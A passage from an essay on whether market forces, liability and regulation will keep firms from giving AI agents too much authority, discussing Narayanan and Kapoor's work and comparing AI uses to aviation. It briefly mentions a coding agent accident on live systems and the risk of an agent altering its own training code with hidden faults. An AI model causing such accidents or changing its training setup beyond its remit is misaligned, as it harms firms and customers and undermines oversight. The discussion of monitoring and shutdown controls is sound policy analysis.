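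Buyers could discover that fault by counting cases, but they learn much less about rare disasters this way. Suppose two suppliers each have 100 customers for five years. One supplier's agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster for each customer each year, and the other's has a one-in-10,000 chance. The more dangerous supplier still has a 61% chance of getting through the five years without a disaster. If it is also cheaper, it will probably win customers from the safer one.

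### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about firms' incentives. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can remain in control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its environment. They would rather stop capable systems from gaining too much power than rely on giving powerful ones the right goals. This is close to withholding critical authority.

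They expect market forces to provide most of the incentive for restraint, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. A firm will also want to see a system succeed at minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Where firms can push the cost of accidents onto others, regulation has to make the firms pay it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every AI action usually ends with that person approving everything or a less safe competitor taking the business. They prefer audits, monitoring, least privilege, reversible actions and automatic shutdowns, which preserve more of AI's value.

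They also accept that firms have often raced to cut safety, citing American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case firms could make workers or customers bear the cost, and the race ended once regulation made the firms bear it. That history supports liability and inspection. But many people died before the rules arrived, and a society can't learn this way from a disaster it doesn't recover from.

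Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent example is driverless cars, where they think safety helped determine which companies succeeded. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its permits, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its driverless unit. The comparison covers only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, was still selling cars while it faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

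"AI as Normal Technology" reported in 2025 that AI had not been adopted rapidly for tasks with serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. Software is now a partial counterexample. Companies have given coding agents access to live systems within a couple of years, despite accidents like the one at PocketOS. Banks' refusal to admit outside agents fits the paper's observation better.

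Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. In their view, existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Like the customers' backups, resilience reduces the loss, so less depends on each firm's restraint.

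Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting present arrangements for their own sake, citing bans on AI legal advice and resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. Such limits fail the value claim. Slow drug trials are a harder case. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could speed up the trials without losing the protection they give.

### Which industries resemble aviation?

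Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where competition made companies rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. After a crash, people can usually identify the vehicle and its maker, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards.

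The table applies that contrast to the uses of AI where authority matters most.

| Use of AI | Who bears the harm | Can they trace it? | Like aviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Passengers and people nearby | Usually at once | Yes |
| Insulin pumps | The wearer | Often, from the pump's records | Yes |
| Bank payments | The customer or the bank | Usually, from the bank's records | Yes for theft, less so for honest mistakes |
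| Office agents at small firms | The firm and its customers | Often, but the firm may be unable to pay | Partly |
| Automated trading | Anyone in the market | Rarely, if many firms' agents act together | No |
| Advice to millions of people | The users and those around them | Rarely | No |
| Training the next AI model | Possibly everyone | Perhaps only when it is too late | No |

In the first three uses, firms already have good reasons to keep some limits, and better liability rules or insurance could strengthen those reasons. A small firm's incentives could come closer to those in aviation if the law required it either to insure against the largest loss its agents could cause or to narrow their permissions until it could afford that loss.

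Trading, advice to large numbers of people, and AI research need rules that apply before anyone proves harm, because compensation would come too late or never reach the right people. Exchanges can halt trading automatically, and have done so more readily since the "flash crash" of 2010, but AI research has no equivalent yet. A laboratory that lets an agent change its training code benefits from faster progress, while others could bear most of the harm from a hidden fault.

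Military AI resembles aviation least, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis. Its victims are often foreigners who can't sue, and secrecy hides many mistakes. The defence architect in Bosch and colleagues' study said that national law, not technology, kept a person responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change quickly in a war.
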